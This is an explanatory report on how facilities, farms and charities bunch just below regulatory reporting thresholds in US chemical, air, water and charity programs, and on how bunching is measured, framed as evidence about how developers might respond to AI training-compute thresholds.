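# Bunching below reporting thresholds in toxic release and chemical risk programs, and what it predicts for AI compute thresholds

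## The two chemical reporting programs and their cutoffs

The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) and the Risk Management Program (RMP) require industrial facilities in the United States to report to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on dangerous chemicals. The TRI is a public register of toxic chemical releases, updated every year. The RMP is an accident-prevention rule for processes that hold large amounts of substances that could cause poisoning, fires or explosions if they escaped. Both apply only above a set quantity of a chemical, called the reporting threshold or cutoff. A small increase past the threshold can take a facility from few or no duties to the full set.

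A firm near the cutoff therefore has a reason to stay below it. Bunching is an excess of firms just on the unregulated side of a cutoff, compared with a smooth distribution. At a 10,000-pound cutoff, unusually many facilities would have slightly less than 10,000 pounds and unusually few would have slightly more.

Lawmakers have since adopted similar cutoffs for artificial intelligence. The European Union and California attach duties to AI models, or to their developers, once training a model takes more than a fixed number of operations, 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in California. The chemical programs are an obvious place to look for evidence on whether developers will size their training runs to stay just under those cutoffs, because facilities have had the same incentive for decades. The programs' data are limited, though, because a facility below a cutoff usually files nothing and so doesn't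 appear in them. How much the data can show depends on who must report, and on what quantity.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas leaked from the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Concern over the disaster led Congress to pass the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, according to *EPA Revises Hazardous Chemical Inventory Reporting Regulations* (2026), a notice from AIHA, an association of industrial hygienists. Section 313 of the act created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI).

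The register puts no limit on what a plant may release. Each facility works out how much of each listed chemical it sent into air, water and land during the year and reports the figures to EPA, which publishes them under the facility's name. Any pressure to cut releases comes from the publicity. The political scientists Michael Kraft, Troy Abel and Mark Stephan, in a paper in EPA's workshop proceedings *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), cite a survey in which over half of corporate leaders acknowledged that pressure from community activists had affected their companies' behavior. They also repeat EPA's warning that many of the figures are estimates rather than measurements, and that companies differ in how they estimate.

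A facility must report on a chemical if it meets three conditions:

- It belongs to a covered industry. At first this meant manufacturing; since the 1998 reporting year it has also meant metal and coal mining, power plants that burn coal or oil, hazardous waste treatment and a few other sectors.
- It has ten or more full-time-equivalent employees, which works out at 20,000 paid hours a year.
- During the calendar year it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of the chemical, or "otherwise uses" more than 10,000 pounds.

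Processing a chemical means preparing it for sale, usually as part of a product, as when a paint maker blends in a solvent. "Otherwise use" covers nearly all other uses, such as degreasing metal parts with the same solvent. The quantity thresholds apply separately to each chemical and each activity. A plant that processes 24,000 pounds of toluene into paint and uses another 9,000 pounds to clean its equipment does not have to report on toluene, even though it handled 33,000 pounds in the year. If it had processed 25,100 pounds, it would have had to report its toluene releases from both activities.

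Congress lowered the cutoff for manufacturing and processing in steps, from 75,000 pounds for 1987 to 50,000 for 1988 and 25,000 for 1989. The 10,000-pound cutoff for other uses applied from the start. Each reduction brought in plants that may have been releasing the chemical all along, which makes the register harder to use as a history of pollution. Kraft, Abel and Stephan note that most of the much-praised fall in reported releases came in the program's first five years, which overlap with the years when the set of reporting plants was changing.

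EPA may change a chemical's cutoff by rule if the new one still captures a substantial majority of the chemical's releases at the facilities in the program. In 1999 it lowered the cutoffs for chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living tissue. The cutoff is now 100 pounds for some of these, 10 pounds for the most persistent (including mercury and PCBs), and 0.1 gram for dioxins. Congress set the cutoff at 100 pounds for the industrial chemicals known as PFAS when it added the first of them to the list in 2019. The general cutoffs would have missed most releases of all these chemicals. Dioxins, for example, are unwanted by-products that a plant makes by the gram.

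The program also has a smaller cutoff. A plant that exceeds the reporting threshold for an ordinary chemical may file a short certification with no release figures if it handles no more than a million pounds of the chemical over the year and has no more than 500 pounds of it in releases and other waste. EPA raised the 500-pound limit to 5,000 pounds in 2006, with a cap of 2,000 pounds on releases, and Congress reversed the change in 2009.

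### Use above the line, releases in the report

The TRI's cutoff depends on how much of a chemical a plant manufactures, processes or uses, but the plant reports how much it releases. This difference causes much of the difficulty in interpreting the register.

A plant that cleans metal parts might use 10,200 pounds of a solvent in one year and release 7,000 pounds into the air as it evaporates. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases about 6,800. Because its use is now below the 10,000-pound cutoff, it files no report, and its releases on the register go from 7,000 pounds to a blank. An analyst who reads the blank as zero would record a cut of 7,000 pounds, when the actual cut was about 200. This error, called truncation bias, arises whether the plant cut its use to avoid reporting or just had a slow year.

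Conversely, a plant that processes 30,000 pounds of a chemical in sealed equipment and releases only five pounds must still report. Capturing fumes or treating wastewater therefore doesn't help a firm get below the main cutoff. The firm has to reduce the quantity it uses, or at least the quantity it counts as used.

The federal register does not record how much of each chemical a plant used, a figure that would settle most of these questions. Massachusetts is an exception. Its Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA) requires facilities to report chemical use as well as releases, but only once they reach a cutoff.

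### The Risk Management Program

The RMP comes from a different statute, the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, and deals with sudden accidents. *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a history of the rules by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, dates the list of regulated substances to 1994 and the accident-prevention requirements to 1996.

EPA set a threshold quantity for each listed substance, taking into account how toxic, flammable and volatile it is. The rule applies to a facility that holds more than that amount in a single process. The threshold is 2,500 pounds for chlorine and 10,000 pounds for flammable substances such as propane. It is also 10,000 pounds for anhydrous ammonia, which is a common refrigerant in cold stores and food plants and is also used as a farm fertilizer. Connected tanks count as one process, as do separate tanks close enough together for a single release to involve both. A facility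 therefore cannot get below the threshold merely by dividing its ammonia between two neighboring tanks.

The RMP threshold applies to the largest amount present at any one time, while the TRI counts the total used over a year. A factory that receives 8,000 pounds of ammonia every week, and empties the tank before the next delivery, uses more than 400,000 pounds a year without reaching the RMP threshold. A food plant with 12,000 pounds circulating in its refrigeration system is over that threshold all year, but the TRI counts only the ammonia the plant adds to the system that year, perhaps a few hundred pounds. The same site can therefore be above one threshold and below the other for the same chemical, and a firm would have to limit the amount it holds at once to avoid the RMP threshold, or its annual use to avoid the TRI threshold.

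Facilities above the threshold must develop a risk management plan and submit it to EPA, according to JD Supra's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements*. The plan takes considerable work. The operator models a worst-case release, which for a toxic gas means the largest vessel emptying in ten minutes, and estimates how far the cloud would travel and how many people live within that distance. The operator also lists the serious accidents of the past five years, coordinates with local emergency services, and revises the plan at least every five years.

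Other duties depend on which of three levels the process falls into. Program 1 covers processes whose worst-case release would not reach the public and that have had no recent accident with serious off-site effects. It requires little more than the plan itself. Program 3 has the heaviest requirements, including a formal study of what could go wrong, written procedures for changing equipment, and a compliance audit every three years. It covers processes in certain industries and processes already subject to the Process Safety Management standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. Program 2 covers all other processes. OSHA's threshold for anhydrous ammonia is also 10,000 pounds, so a food plant that reaches it may take on two sets of duties at once.

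Under EPA's guidance *Updating RMP if substance no longer held in excess of threshold quantity*, a process is no longer covered once a facility cuts production or storage and holds less than the threshold quantity. Within six months, the facility must revise and resubmit its plan if it has other covered processes, or deregister if it has none. The RMP program therefore has a record of facilities that dropped below the threshold, but not of a facility whose designers chose a 9,500-pound system from the start.

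A facility below the threshold quantity is still subject to the general duty clause in the same section of the Clean Air Act. The clause requires anyone who handles extremely hazardous substances to identify the hazards, design and maintain a safe facility, and limit the harm if a release happens. It applies at any quantity and covers substances that are not on the RMP list, and EPA can enforce it with inspections and penalties. But a firm that stays below the threshold avoids the prescribed safety program, and the clause does not require a plan, a worst-case model or a filing, so EPA has no register of the facilities that are subject only to the clause.

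*Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, published in September 2026 by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that wants stricter rules, counts over 2,800 incidents and 113 deaths since 2004 at facilities in the program. This count also excludes facilities that hold less than the threshold quantity, so it cannot show whether keeping inventories just under the threshold makes anyone safer.

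### Where the programs stand in late 2026

The TRI's general cutoffs are still the ones Congress wrote into the 1986 act. EPA amended other rules under that act in a final rule of June 22, 2026. According to AIHA, those amendments changed hazardous chemical inventory reporting, a separate duty to tell local emergency planners what a site has in stock.

The RMP's requirements have been less stable. EPA added new ones in 2017, most of which never took effect, and rescinded or modified some of them in 2019. It restored many in 2024, then announced in March 2025 that it was reconsidering those as well, according to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026). These reversals raised and lowered the burden on covered facilities but left the threshold quantities unchanged.

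EPA's latest proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published on February 24, 2026, follows the same pattern. It would undo or narrow much of the 2024 rule, including its provisions on third-party audits, employee participation and public access to information. It does not propose to revise the threshold quantities, and EPA states that the general duty clause keeps its existing scope. Two smaller parts of the proposal concern the definition of a retail facility, which affects who is in the program, and the information collected on the deregistration form, which affects what EPA knows about facilities that leave.

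EPA estimates the savings at roughly $235 million to $242 million a year. About 70% of that, nearly $170 million, comes from removing the 2024 rule's requirement that some facilities put safer technologies into practice after studying the alternatives. According to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), a law firm's summary, the requirement to analyze safer alternatives applies to many petroleum refining and chemical manufacturing processes, and EPA would keep it only for certain newly built ones. A cold store deciding between 9,900 and 10,100 pounds of ammonia would therefore see little of the saving and would have much the same reasons as before to stay under the threshold.

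EPA had not finalized the proposal by early fall. Spencer Fane reported on August 7 that it had drawn about 31,000 comments and was still under review at EPA, with a final rule likely in late 2026. Earthjustice still called it a proposal on September 24. Facilities must comply with the existing requirements until EPA issues a final rule, and would then have three years to meet the new or modified provisions.

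## How a cutoff produces bunching and how it is measured

*Bunching* (Kleven 2016), a review of research on many kinds of cutoffs, distinguishes a notch, where the level of costs jumps, from a kink, where only the rate changes. An income tax bracket is a kink because someone who earns one dollar past the limit pays the higher rate only on that dollar. Reporting thresholds such as the TRI and RMP cutoffs are notches because a firm's costs jump when it crosses them.

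### Which plants gain by stopping short

In a hypothetical example, reporting on a solvent costs a plant $3,000 a year, including staff time and unwelcome publicity. The plant loses $2 in profit for each pound of solvent it gives up. It must report if it uses more than 10,000 pounds, so it is exempt at exactly 10,000.

A plant that would otherwise use 10,800 pounds would lose $1,600 by cutting back to 10,000. Reporting would cost it $3,000, so it cuts back. A plant that would otherwise use 12,000 pounds would lose $4,000 by cutting back, so it uses the full amount and reports. The two costs are equal at 11,500 pounds, which is the cutoff plus 1,500 pounds (the $3,000 reporting cost divided by the $2 lost per pound cut).

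If every plant made this calculation, all those that wanted to use between 10,000 and 11,500 pounds would use 10,000. Plants would pile up at the cutoff, none would fall in the 1,500 pounds above it, and the rest of the distribution would not change. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021) derive the same pattern in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* for workers who owe a lump-sum tax once their income passes a certain level. Nobody chooses an income in a range just above that level.

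If each pound a plant gives up costs it a constant $2, doubling the reporting cost to $6,000 doubles the empty range to 3,000 pounds. The constant cost is a simplification, because a plant that was using its most profitable quantity loses almost nothing on the first pound it gives up and more on each pound after that. If the loss per pound rises steadily from zero, the total loss grows with the square of the cut, so doubling the reporting cost widens the range by only about 40%. A modest reporting cost can also lead a plant to cut its use by a fair amount, because the first pounds it gives up cost it so little.

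Real data rarely show an empty range just above the cutoff, because some managers don't know the rule and others can't adjust. For example, a customer's order may fix the year's production, or the solvent may come in large containers. Some plants therefore stay just above the cutoff even though they would have gained by moving below it, and the pile below is smaller than the model predicts.

### Estimating how many plants responded

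To measure bunching, an analyst needs to know how many plants would have been near the cutoff if it had not existed. Nobody can observe this distribution, called the counterfactual, so the analyst estimates it from plants farther away. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025), in *Searching for Smurfs*, a study of money laundering, use a typical version of the procedure:

1. Sort the observations into bins by size, with the cutoff on the boundary between two bins.
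2. Leave out the bins near the cutoff, where people may have moved, and fit a smooth curve through the rest.
3. Extend the curve across the omitted bins and compare it with the actual counts. A surplus below the cutoff and a shortage above it both point to bunching.
4. Repeat the calculation on thousands of random resamples of the data to see how much the estimate varies by chance.

In the invented example, suppose the bins are 500 pounds wide and the curve predicts 40 plants in each. The range from 10,000 to 11,500 pounds covers three bins, so 120 plants could gain by bunching. The bin that ends at 10,000 pounds holds 70 plants, 30 more than predicted. If those 30 came from above the cutoff, a quarter of the plants that could gain responded, and the three bins above the cutoff should hold 90 plants instead of 120. When the data cover both sides of the cutoff, the analyst can check whether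 the surplus and the shortage match.

The estimate of a quarter also assumes that reporting costs $3,000. At 40 plants per 500 pounds, the first 375 pounds above the cutoff would normally contain 30 plants, so the same surplus would appear if reporting cost only $750 and every plant that could gain responded. The counts above the cutoff would differ, however. With a $750 cost, the first 375 pounds would be empty and the bins beyond them normal, whereas with a $3,000 cost and a quarter of plants responding, a smaller shortage would extend to 11,500 pounds.

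Jensen and colleagues looked for bunching at Spar Nord, a Danish bank that reviews transactions above certain secret amounts. Criminals who knew these limits could split a large payment into smaller ones just below them. The researchers found no surplus of transactions just below the limits, as one would expect if the limits had stayed secret. Like chemical reporting thresholds, the $10,000 threshold above which US banks must report cash transactions is published. Criminals split their deposits to stay below it, and Congress outlawed the practice in 1986.

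The method makes two assumptions. The first is that the counterfactual distribution is smooth, so a curve fitted to bins far from the cutoff gives the right count near it. The second is that firms move only from above the cutoff to below it, and only from within a certain distance. A company that used 18,000 pounds at one site and split the work between two sites would violate the second assumption, because it would add two plants below the cutoff without leaving a gap just above it.

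### Where the estimates fail

Rounding can produce bunching even when no one is avoiding the rule. People often write down round numbers like 10,000 pounds, especially when they are estimating, and a batch size or storage tank may happen to match that amount. To check for this, an analyst can look for similar bunching at 9,000 or 11,000 pounds, or in years before the rule existed.

Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, works out how much harder such a background pile makes the estimate. The analysis concerns kinks, but the difficulty of separating two groups at the same point arises at notches as well. Huang proves that even the best possible estimate has an error, up to a constant and a ceiling, of

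√((γ + d) / (n·d²)) + d^s

where n is the number of observations, d is the size of the incentive, γ is the share of observations that would sit at the cutoff anyway, and s describes how smooth the counterfactual is. The first term is sampling error. With no background pile (γ = 0) it shrinks to 1/√(n·d), so an incentive half as large calls for twice as many observations. With a substantial background pile it is roughly proportional to 1/√(n·d²), and the same change calls for four times as many. The second term comes from not knowing the counterfactual near the cutoff, and no amount of extra data of the same kind reduces it. Huang also takes γ as known, which in practice means that the analyst must have learned it from somewhere else.

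Measurement error has the opposite effect. If a plant uses 9,950 pounds and its engineer estimates 10,300, the plant appears just above the cutoff instead of just below it. Many such errors shrink the surplus below the cutoff and fill the gap above it, which can hide real avoidance.

Bunching is harder to detect when counts are small. When an analyst expects 40 plants in a bin, chance typically moves the count by about six, so 70 plants is far outside that range. When the analyst expects four plants, seven is the same 75% surplus, but chance would produce seven or more about one time in nine. In simulations by Jensen and colleagues with 250,000 transactions, most versions of their method detected splitting when launderers had split one transaction in a thousand. With 50,000 transactions, the method missed splitting at that rate and needed a rate of one in two hundred to detect it.

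A finding of no bunching can be misleading for the same reason. According to Huang, a standard confidence interval shrinks to a single point when the sample contains no bunchers. The study would then report a response of exactly zero with no margin of error, even if some firms respond and the sample was too small to include any that do.

The estimated response can depend as much on the assumed shape of the counterfactual curve as on the data. Bertanha and colleagues reanalyzed how US households respond to the Earned Income Tax Credit, a well-known case of bunching at a kink. For married people with self-employment income, the usual method gave an elasticity of 0.77, meaning that income changes by 0.77% for each 1% change in the share of an extra dollar the household keeps. A method that accounted for household characteristics gave 0.55, and one that assumed only a limit on the curve's steepness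 gave a minimum of 0.48. At a kink, any elasticity is consistent with the data under some counterfactual. A notch reduces this problem because the width of the empty range above it gives information about the response, as long as the data show that range clearly.

Some economists report bounds instead of a single number. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) shows that assuming the counterfactual distribution slopes downward near the cutoff gives only a lower bound on the average response among those who bunch. That assumption would suit the many industries that have more small plants than large ones.

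The most serious problem is the lack of data below the cutoff. In the invented example, an analyst who could see only plants above 10,000 pounds would find 90 plants where a curve predicts 120. The missing 30 might have reduced their use to the cutoff, closed, switched to another solvent, or failed to file. The curve would also be less reliable, because it would be fitted only to bins above the cutoff. The problem is worse in the federal TRI, which lacks use figures even for plants above the cutoff.

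### Air permits: both sides on record

Clean Air Act permits avoid that problem because plants on both sides of the cutoff hold them, and each permit lists the quantity that determines which side the plant is on. Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025), in *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, assembled 426,968 yearly records on 46,348 facilities in nine states, from the 1990s to the 2020s. About half of the records come from Illinois.

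The cutoff applies to a plant's potential to emit, which is the tons of a pollutant it could release in a year given its design, its control equipment and any permit limit on its operating hours. A plant at or above the cutoff is a "major source". The cutoff is normally 100 tons, but 25 tons in areas with extreme air pollution and 10 tons in the district around Los Angeles. Major sources must meet tighter standards and renew their permits more often. In areas that fail national air quality standards, they must also buy offsets for their pollution.

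Ozaltun and colleagues find substantial bunching and conclude that many large firms shrink to avoid the rules. They plot the distribution separately for each cutoff, which helps with the rounding problem. Apart from the rule, a plant that faces a 25-ton cutoff has no more reason to end up just under 25 tons than a plant that faces a 100-ton cutoff. However, most of the evidence concerns the 100-ton cutoff, which applies to 82% of the records. The 25-ton cutoff applies to 15% and the 10-ton cutoff to only 2%.

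Major sources also score 0.5 standard deviations higher than plants below the cutoff on an enforcement index that combines inspections, certifications, violations and penalties. Some of that gap may exist because firms that can easily stay below the cutoff differ from those that can't. Even so, a firm that crosses the cutoff can expect more attention from regulators as well as stricter standards. Crossing it therefore probably costs much more than a duty only to report would, and firms should respond more strongly.

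In their slides, Ozaltun and colleagues describe potential to emit as hard, though not impossible, to manipulate. Consultants and EPA calculate it unit by unit. The researchers also plot actual emissions, taken from state inventories, for plants within 20 tons of the cutoff. If plants just below the cutoff had lowered their potential to emit only on paper, their actual emissions would be unusually high relative to their stated potential. The slides present this comparison only in charts, with no estimate or stated conclusion, so it is weak evidence for or against such manipulation.

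The charts show that plants near the cutoff emit, on average, only about a fifth of their potential. A plant with that much slack could accept a limit on its operating hours, lower its potential emissions from 105 tons to 99, and still release as much as before. Bunching just under 100 tons is therefore good evidence that firms respond to the rule, but much weaker evidence that they pollute less because of it.

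Ozaltun and colleagues also fit a model similar to the one in the invented example, with an extra cost for each ton that a major source emits. They estimate that the smallest plant that chooses to be regulated has a potential of 123.6 tons, with a standard error of about 1.6 tons. This implies that a firm would rather stop at 100 tons than operate as a major source between 100 and 123.6 tons. That range is about 24% of the cutoff, compared with 15% in the invented example.

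The figure's precision depends on the model, which assumes that productivity across firms follows a power law, a distribution with many small values and a few very large ones. The model also lets a plant's recorded potential vary by about 8% around the amount the firm intended, to account for plants that appear in the data inside the supposedly empty range. The preliminary slides date from September 2025 and appear to be the only public version as of late 2026. They list the results on alternative policies as forthcoming.

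### Charities: a cutoff that adds only paperwork

A cutoff for US charities comes closer to a pure reporting threshold. Until 2008, a charity with more than $100,000 in yearly receipts had to file the full Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Most smaller charities could file a shorter form, unless they held more than $250,000 in assets. The IRS estimated that the full form took 260 hours and the short form 164, including record-keeping. Because both forms record receipts, researchers can see charities on both sides of the cutoff.

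Marx (2018), in *The Cost of Requiring Charities to Report Financial Information*, applies the notch model to charities. If the longer reporting form takes 100 extra hours and an hour costs $13, no charity should report receipts between $100,000 and $101,300, because it would do better to turn the money away. Using the standard bunching method, Marx estimates that the average charity gives up $750 to $1,000 of reported income to avoid the longer form. Charities that bunched also had lower income in the long run, which suggests that they did forgo the money rather than just misreport it for a year.

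Many charities instead filed late or not at all when they first owed the longer form. Marx finds that this was at least as common as bunching, and that these charities disappeared from the data for a year and a half on average. Their absence leaves a gap above the cutoff that an analyst could mistake for an effect of bunching. The error can be large. Marx calculates that lowering the cutoff would be worthwhile if each extra report were worth more than $55 to society, while the standard method would put that figure above $750.

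Charities that had previously been above the cutoff showed no tendency to reduce their receipts to get back under it. Marx takes this as a sign that much of the cost comes in the first year, when a charity has to set up new records and learn the form. A reporting threshold may therefore affect organizations growing toward it much more than those already past it.

The law can also make it harder to go back below a cutoff after crossing it, but EPA has made this easier for hazardous air pollutants, which have a separate cutoff under the Clean Air Act. Illinois Lawyer Now's *EPA Returns to Prior Approach to Major Source Reclassification* (2026) reports that EPA restored a 2020 rule, effective January 2, 2026, that lets a major source reclassify itself and follow less stringent standards. This gives plants above that cutoff a new reason to reduce their emissions.

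### Hog farms

Federal water pollution rules treat a farm with at least 2,500 hogs as a large operation. Chen and Lade (2018), in *Environmental Regulation of Hog Feeding Operations*, explain that such a farm must obtain a discharge permit and submit a plan for its manure, and may also have to invest in other protective measures. EPA tightened these requirements in 2003 but kept the cutoff.

The timing allows a better test than a single year's data would. *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size Just Below Regulatory Cutoff* (Sneeringer and Key, 2012) compares the 2002 and 2007 agricultural censuses, which count farms both above and below the cutoff. The distribution of farm sizes was smooth around 2,500 hogs in 2002 but had a sharp break there by 2007. If the break came from a habit of rounding to 2,500, or from a standard barn size, it should have appeared in both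 years.

Sneeringer and Key estimate that about 8% of the farms that the rules might have covered stayed just below the cutoff, and as many as 23% in some states. These farms gave up the lower cost per hog of a larger farm. New farms avoided the rules more often, at a rate of 10.5% compared with 7.7% for all farms, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Going Half Hog* (2012). In their original paper, *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (2011), Sneeringer and Key attribute most of the avoidance to farms that entered the business at a size just under the cutoff. It is cheaper to plan a smaller barn than to leave part of an existing one empty. The same reasoning applies to a food company choosing the size of a new ammonia refrigeration system.

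Chen and Lade also find a spike just below 2,500 hogs in Iowa's records, which is visible because the state collects data on much smaller farms than the federal rules cover. The state's records generally include operations with more than 300 animal units, or about 750 hogs, according to Investigate Midwest's *Researchers identify thousands more Iowa livestock facilities than state database shows* (2026). The records are far from complete below that size, and researchers who counted operations down to 50 animal units found thousands that were missing. If the federal cutoff had been 750 hogs, most farms just under it would have been missing from the state's records, so the spike would not have been visible.

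There is also some evidence from Iowa on how the avoidance affected pollution. In *Size-based regulation and water quality*, Chen, Lade and colleagues (2025) matched farm records to downstream water monitors. After the 2003 rules, ammonia levels fell by 6 to 8 percentage points downstream of large farms, but pollution rose downstream of exempt mid-sized farms. The number of mid-sized farms was growing, and the overall effect on water quality was close to zero. In Ohio State University's *Study Uncovers the Impact of Clean Water Act Regulations on Water Quality* (2025), Chen says that the rules encouraged many small and mid-sized farms to enter and stay below the cutoff. The spike alone doesn't show how much of that growth the rules caused, since an 8% avoidance rate near the cutoff is fairly small.

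### Contamination scores in Massachusetts

Hog farmers appear to have changed the actual size of their farms, but after chemical spills in Massachusetts, mostly the recorded severity score changed. From 1993 to 2014, the party responsible for a contaminated site had to hire a licensed contractor to score the site's severity on a state worksheet. A site that scored 350 or more went into a stricter category, with higher permit costs and closer state oversight of the cleanup, so the party that hired the contractor stood to gain from a low score.

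Marion and West (2024), in *Socioeconomic Disparities in Privatized Pollution Remediation*, examined the scores of 11,347 sites and found more than three times as many just below 350 points as just above. To estimate how sites would have scored without the cutoff, they fitted a log-normal curve, a skewed bell shape, to the scores away from it. They chose how wide a range to leave out by testing which width best predicted scores that they had held back. The curve implied that 6.69% of sites should have scored between 350 and 399. Contractors had moved 2.65% of all sites, or about 40% of those that belonged in that range, into the 25 points below the cutoff.

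That rate is not directly comparable with the 8% for hog farms. Marion and West count only sites within 50 points of the cutoff, while the hog estimate, as Chicago Policy Review describes it, covers farms that would have had up to 5,000 hogs, twice the cutoff. Changing a score is also much easier than building a smaller barn.

One worksheet item gives some direct evidence of how contractors did it. The item let them add or subtract up to 50 points for unusual site conditions, at their own discretion. Only 5.4% of all sites received a deduction, but deductions became much more common as the total rose toward 350 and dropped off sharply above it. Setting this item to zero at every site would have increased the number of sites in the strict category by 13%, and removing all of the manipulation would have increased it by more than 20%.

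Bunching below a cutoff looks much the same whether firms have changed their operations or only their paperwork. In *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement*, Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos (2026) note that companies near tax enforcement thresholds adjust their actual revenue, their reported revenue or their legal form. Marion and West had other records for each site, so they could examine more than the bunching itself. Sites that scored just under 350 points were substantially less likely than those just above to reach a cleanup that left no significant risk, and more likely to end with restrictions on land use.

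In April 2014 Massachusetts dropped the score and began classifying sites by a short set of yes-or-no criteria. The share of sites in the most lenient category then fell substantially.

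## Massachusetts: chemicals that drop off the toxics register

Massachusetts also has the most informative records on how facilities behave around the cutoffs for toxic chemical reporting. They come from the Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA), which covers chemical use as well as releases. Lori Snyder (2004), then at Harvard, analyzed them in *The Effect of Reporting Thresholds on the Validity of TRI Data*, a paper for the same EPA workshop where Kraft, Abel and Stephan presented theirs. The journal version, *What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008), appeared under the name Lori Bennear. According to its abstract, up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts may be due to facilities that no longer had to report, and rankings of facilities may be wrong up to 45% of the time.

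Both figures are worst cases, and they measure truncation bias (the error from counting unreported releases as zero) rather than bunching. The study still comes closest to testing how facilities respond to the TRI's reporting thresholds.

### What the state adds to the federal data

The federal data leave out chemical use, so nobody can tell from them whether a plant that stopped reporting on a solvent had stopped using it or was still using an amount just below the cutoff.

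Snyder defines the resulting error formally. A facility's true releases are the sum of y, the amount released, over all the listed chemicals it uses. The register contains the sum of r × y, where r is 1 for a chemical above a reporting threshold and 0 otherwise. The two sums are certain to match only if r is 1 for every listed chemical the facility uses in any amount. An analyst comparing two facilities needs this to be true of both, and an analyst comparing two years needs it to be true in both. A facility that stops using a chemical completely causes no error, because its true releases of that chemical are zero.

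Averaging over the number of reports doesn't remove the problem. In Snyder's example, a facility releases 200 pounds of one chemical, 200 of a second and 150 of a third, an average of 183 pounds per report. If it drops below the threshold for the first chemical, the average falls to 175 pounds, although its releases of the other two haven't changed.

TURA became law in 1989, and facilities began reporting for 1990. The state's list includes every TRI chemical plus those on the federal Superfund list of hazardous substances. A facility that exceeds a federal cutoff for at least one chemical must report every listed chemical that it manufactures, processes or otherwise uses in a combined amount above 10,000 pounds. For example, a paint plant that processes 24,000 pounds of toluene and cleans with another 9,000 is below the federal cutoffs for toluene, but it must report toluene to Massachusetts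 if it exceeds a federal cutoff for any other chemical. Most facilities in the state's data therefore face a single threshold of 10,000 pounds for each chemical, and their reported use shows how far above it they are.

The current statute, Massachusetts General Laws' *Threshold Amounts for Toxic or Hazardous Substances* (2021), is stricter for some substances. It sets a threshold of 1,000 pounds for "higher hazard" substances and adopts the federal threshold wherever EPA has set a lower one.

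Besides reporting, a facility that crosses a TURA threshold must pay an annual fee and prepare a plan that evaluates ways to reduce its use of toxic chemicals, according to *Chemical Legislation in Massachusetts*, a summary by the law firm Keller and Heckman. Facilities in Massachusetts therefore have more reason to stay below the threshold than those that face only the federal rule.

However, the state's records have the same gap as the federal ones. A facility that uses 9,900 pounds of a chemical files nothing on it, so its use is unknown. Marion and West could count the sites just below 350 points in their study of contamination scores in the same state because every site had a score, but nobody can count the facilities just below 10,000 pounds in the TURA data. An optional question on the state's form is a partial substitute, since it lets a facility explain why it no longer reports on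 a chemical.

### Why facilities stopped reporting

From 1990 to 1999, 1,092 facilities filed 23,200 chemical reports with the state. In 3,758 cases, a facility reported on a chemical one year and not the next. Facilities answered the optional question in 1,271 of those cases, or about a third.

In 844 of the answers, or 66%, the facility still used the chemical but in an amount below the reporting threshold. In 96 it had not used the chemical that year, in 87 it had substituted another one, and in 60 it had eliminated the chemical without a substitute. Another 31 answers cited a decline in business. The remaining 153 gave other reasons, most often that the state had taken the chemical off its list.

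The most common answer describes how much of the chemical the facility now used, not why that amount changed. A plant whose use fell from 11,000 pounds to 9,000 because it lost a customer could truthfully have chosen either "below the threshold" or "decline in business". The 844 cases therefore include an unknown number of plants that did nothing to avoid reporting.

Facilities gave no explanation in two-thirds of Snyder's cases. Those that answered had released an average of 16,749 pounds in their last reported year, compared with 18,102 for those that didn't. The difference of 1,353 pounds has a standard error of 4,567, so it could easily be due to chance, but it is also too imprecise to show that the two groups were alike. They differed by a statistically significant amount in 7 of 28 industries and in 4 of 9 years.

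To fill in the missing answers, Snyder estimated a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, on 1,251 of the cases with answers:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁ × (distance from threshold) + β₂ × (releases) + industry and year effects

The probability that a facility stopped reporting because its use had fallen below the threshold but not to zero is p. Distance is the facility's total use in its last reported year minus 10,000 pounds. For a facility with average distance and releases, the model estimates p at 60%. A distance 10% below average raises p by 6.5 percentage points, and releases 10% below average raise it by 3.1 points. Both effects are significant at the 1% level.

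Snyder applied the model to 2,482 unexplained cases and counted a facility as having dropped below the threshold if the predicted probability exceeded 50%. This classified 1,786 cases (72%) that way. Such a rule tends to exaggerate the more common answer because it treats a probability of 55% as a certainty. Adding the 844 direct answers gives 2,630 cases in which a facility still used a chemical it no longer reported.

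Snyder calls the pattern "threshold-regarding behavior", a term from a 1999 study by Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser of managers who adjust their reported earnings to come out just above zero. The term suggests intent, but the regression can't establish it. It includes only facilities that had already stopped reporting, and compares the reasons they gave. Random variation in chemical use would produce the same result. Suppose each plant's use varies randomly from year to year, with a standard deviation of 20%. A plant that uses 11,000 pounds on average would fall below the 10,000-pound threshold in about one year out of three without trying. A plant that averages 20,000 pounds would do so less than one year in a hundred, so if it disappears from the register, it has more likely closed or stopped using the chemical. Plants near the threshold would therefore be more likely to answer "still using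 it, but below the threshold" even if no plant cared about reporting.

Facilities later resumed reporting the chemical in only 379 of the 3,758 cases, which is some evidence against pure chance. If plants had been fluctuating around a steady level of use, more of them should have resumed, although those that stopped near the end of the decade had little time to do so. The low rate suggests that most of the reductions lasted, which would fit deliberate avoidance, but also a long decline in manufacturing or a successful state program to reduce chemical use.

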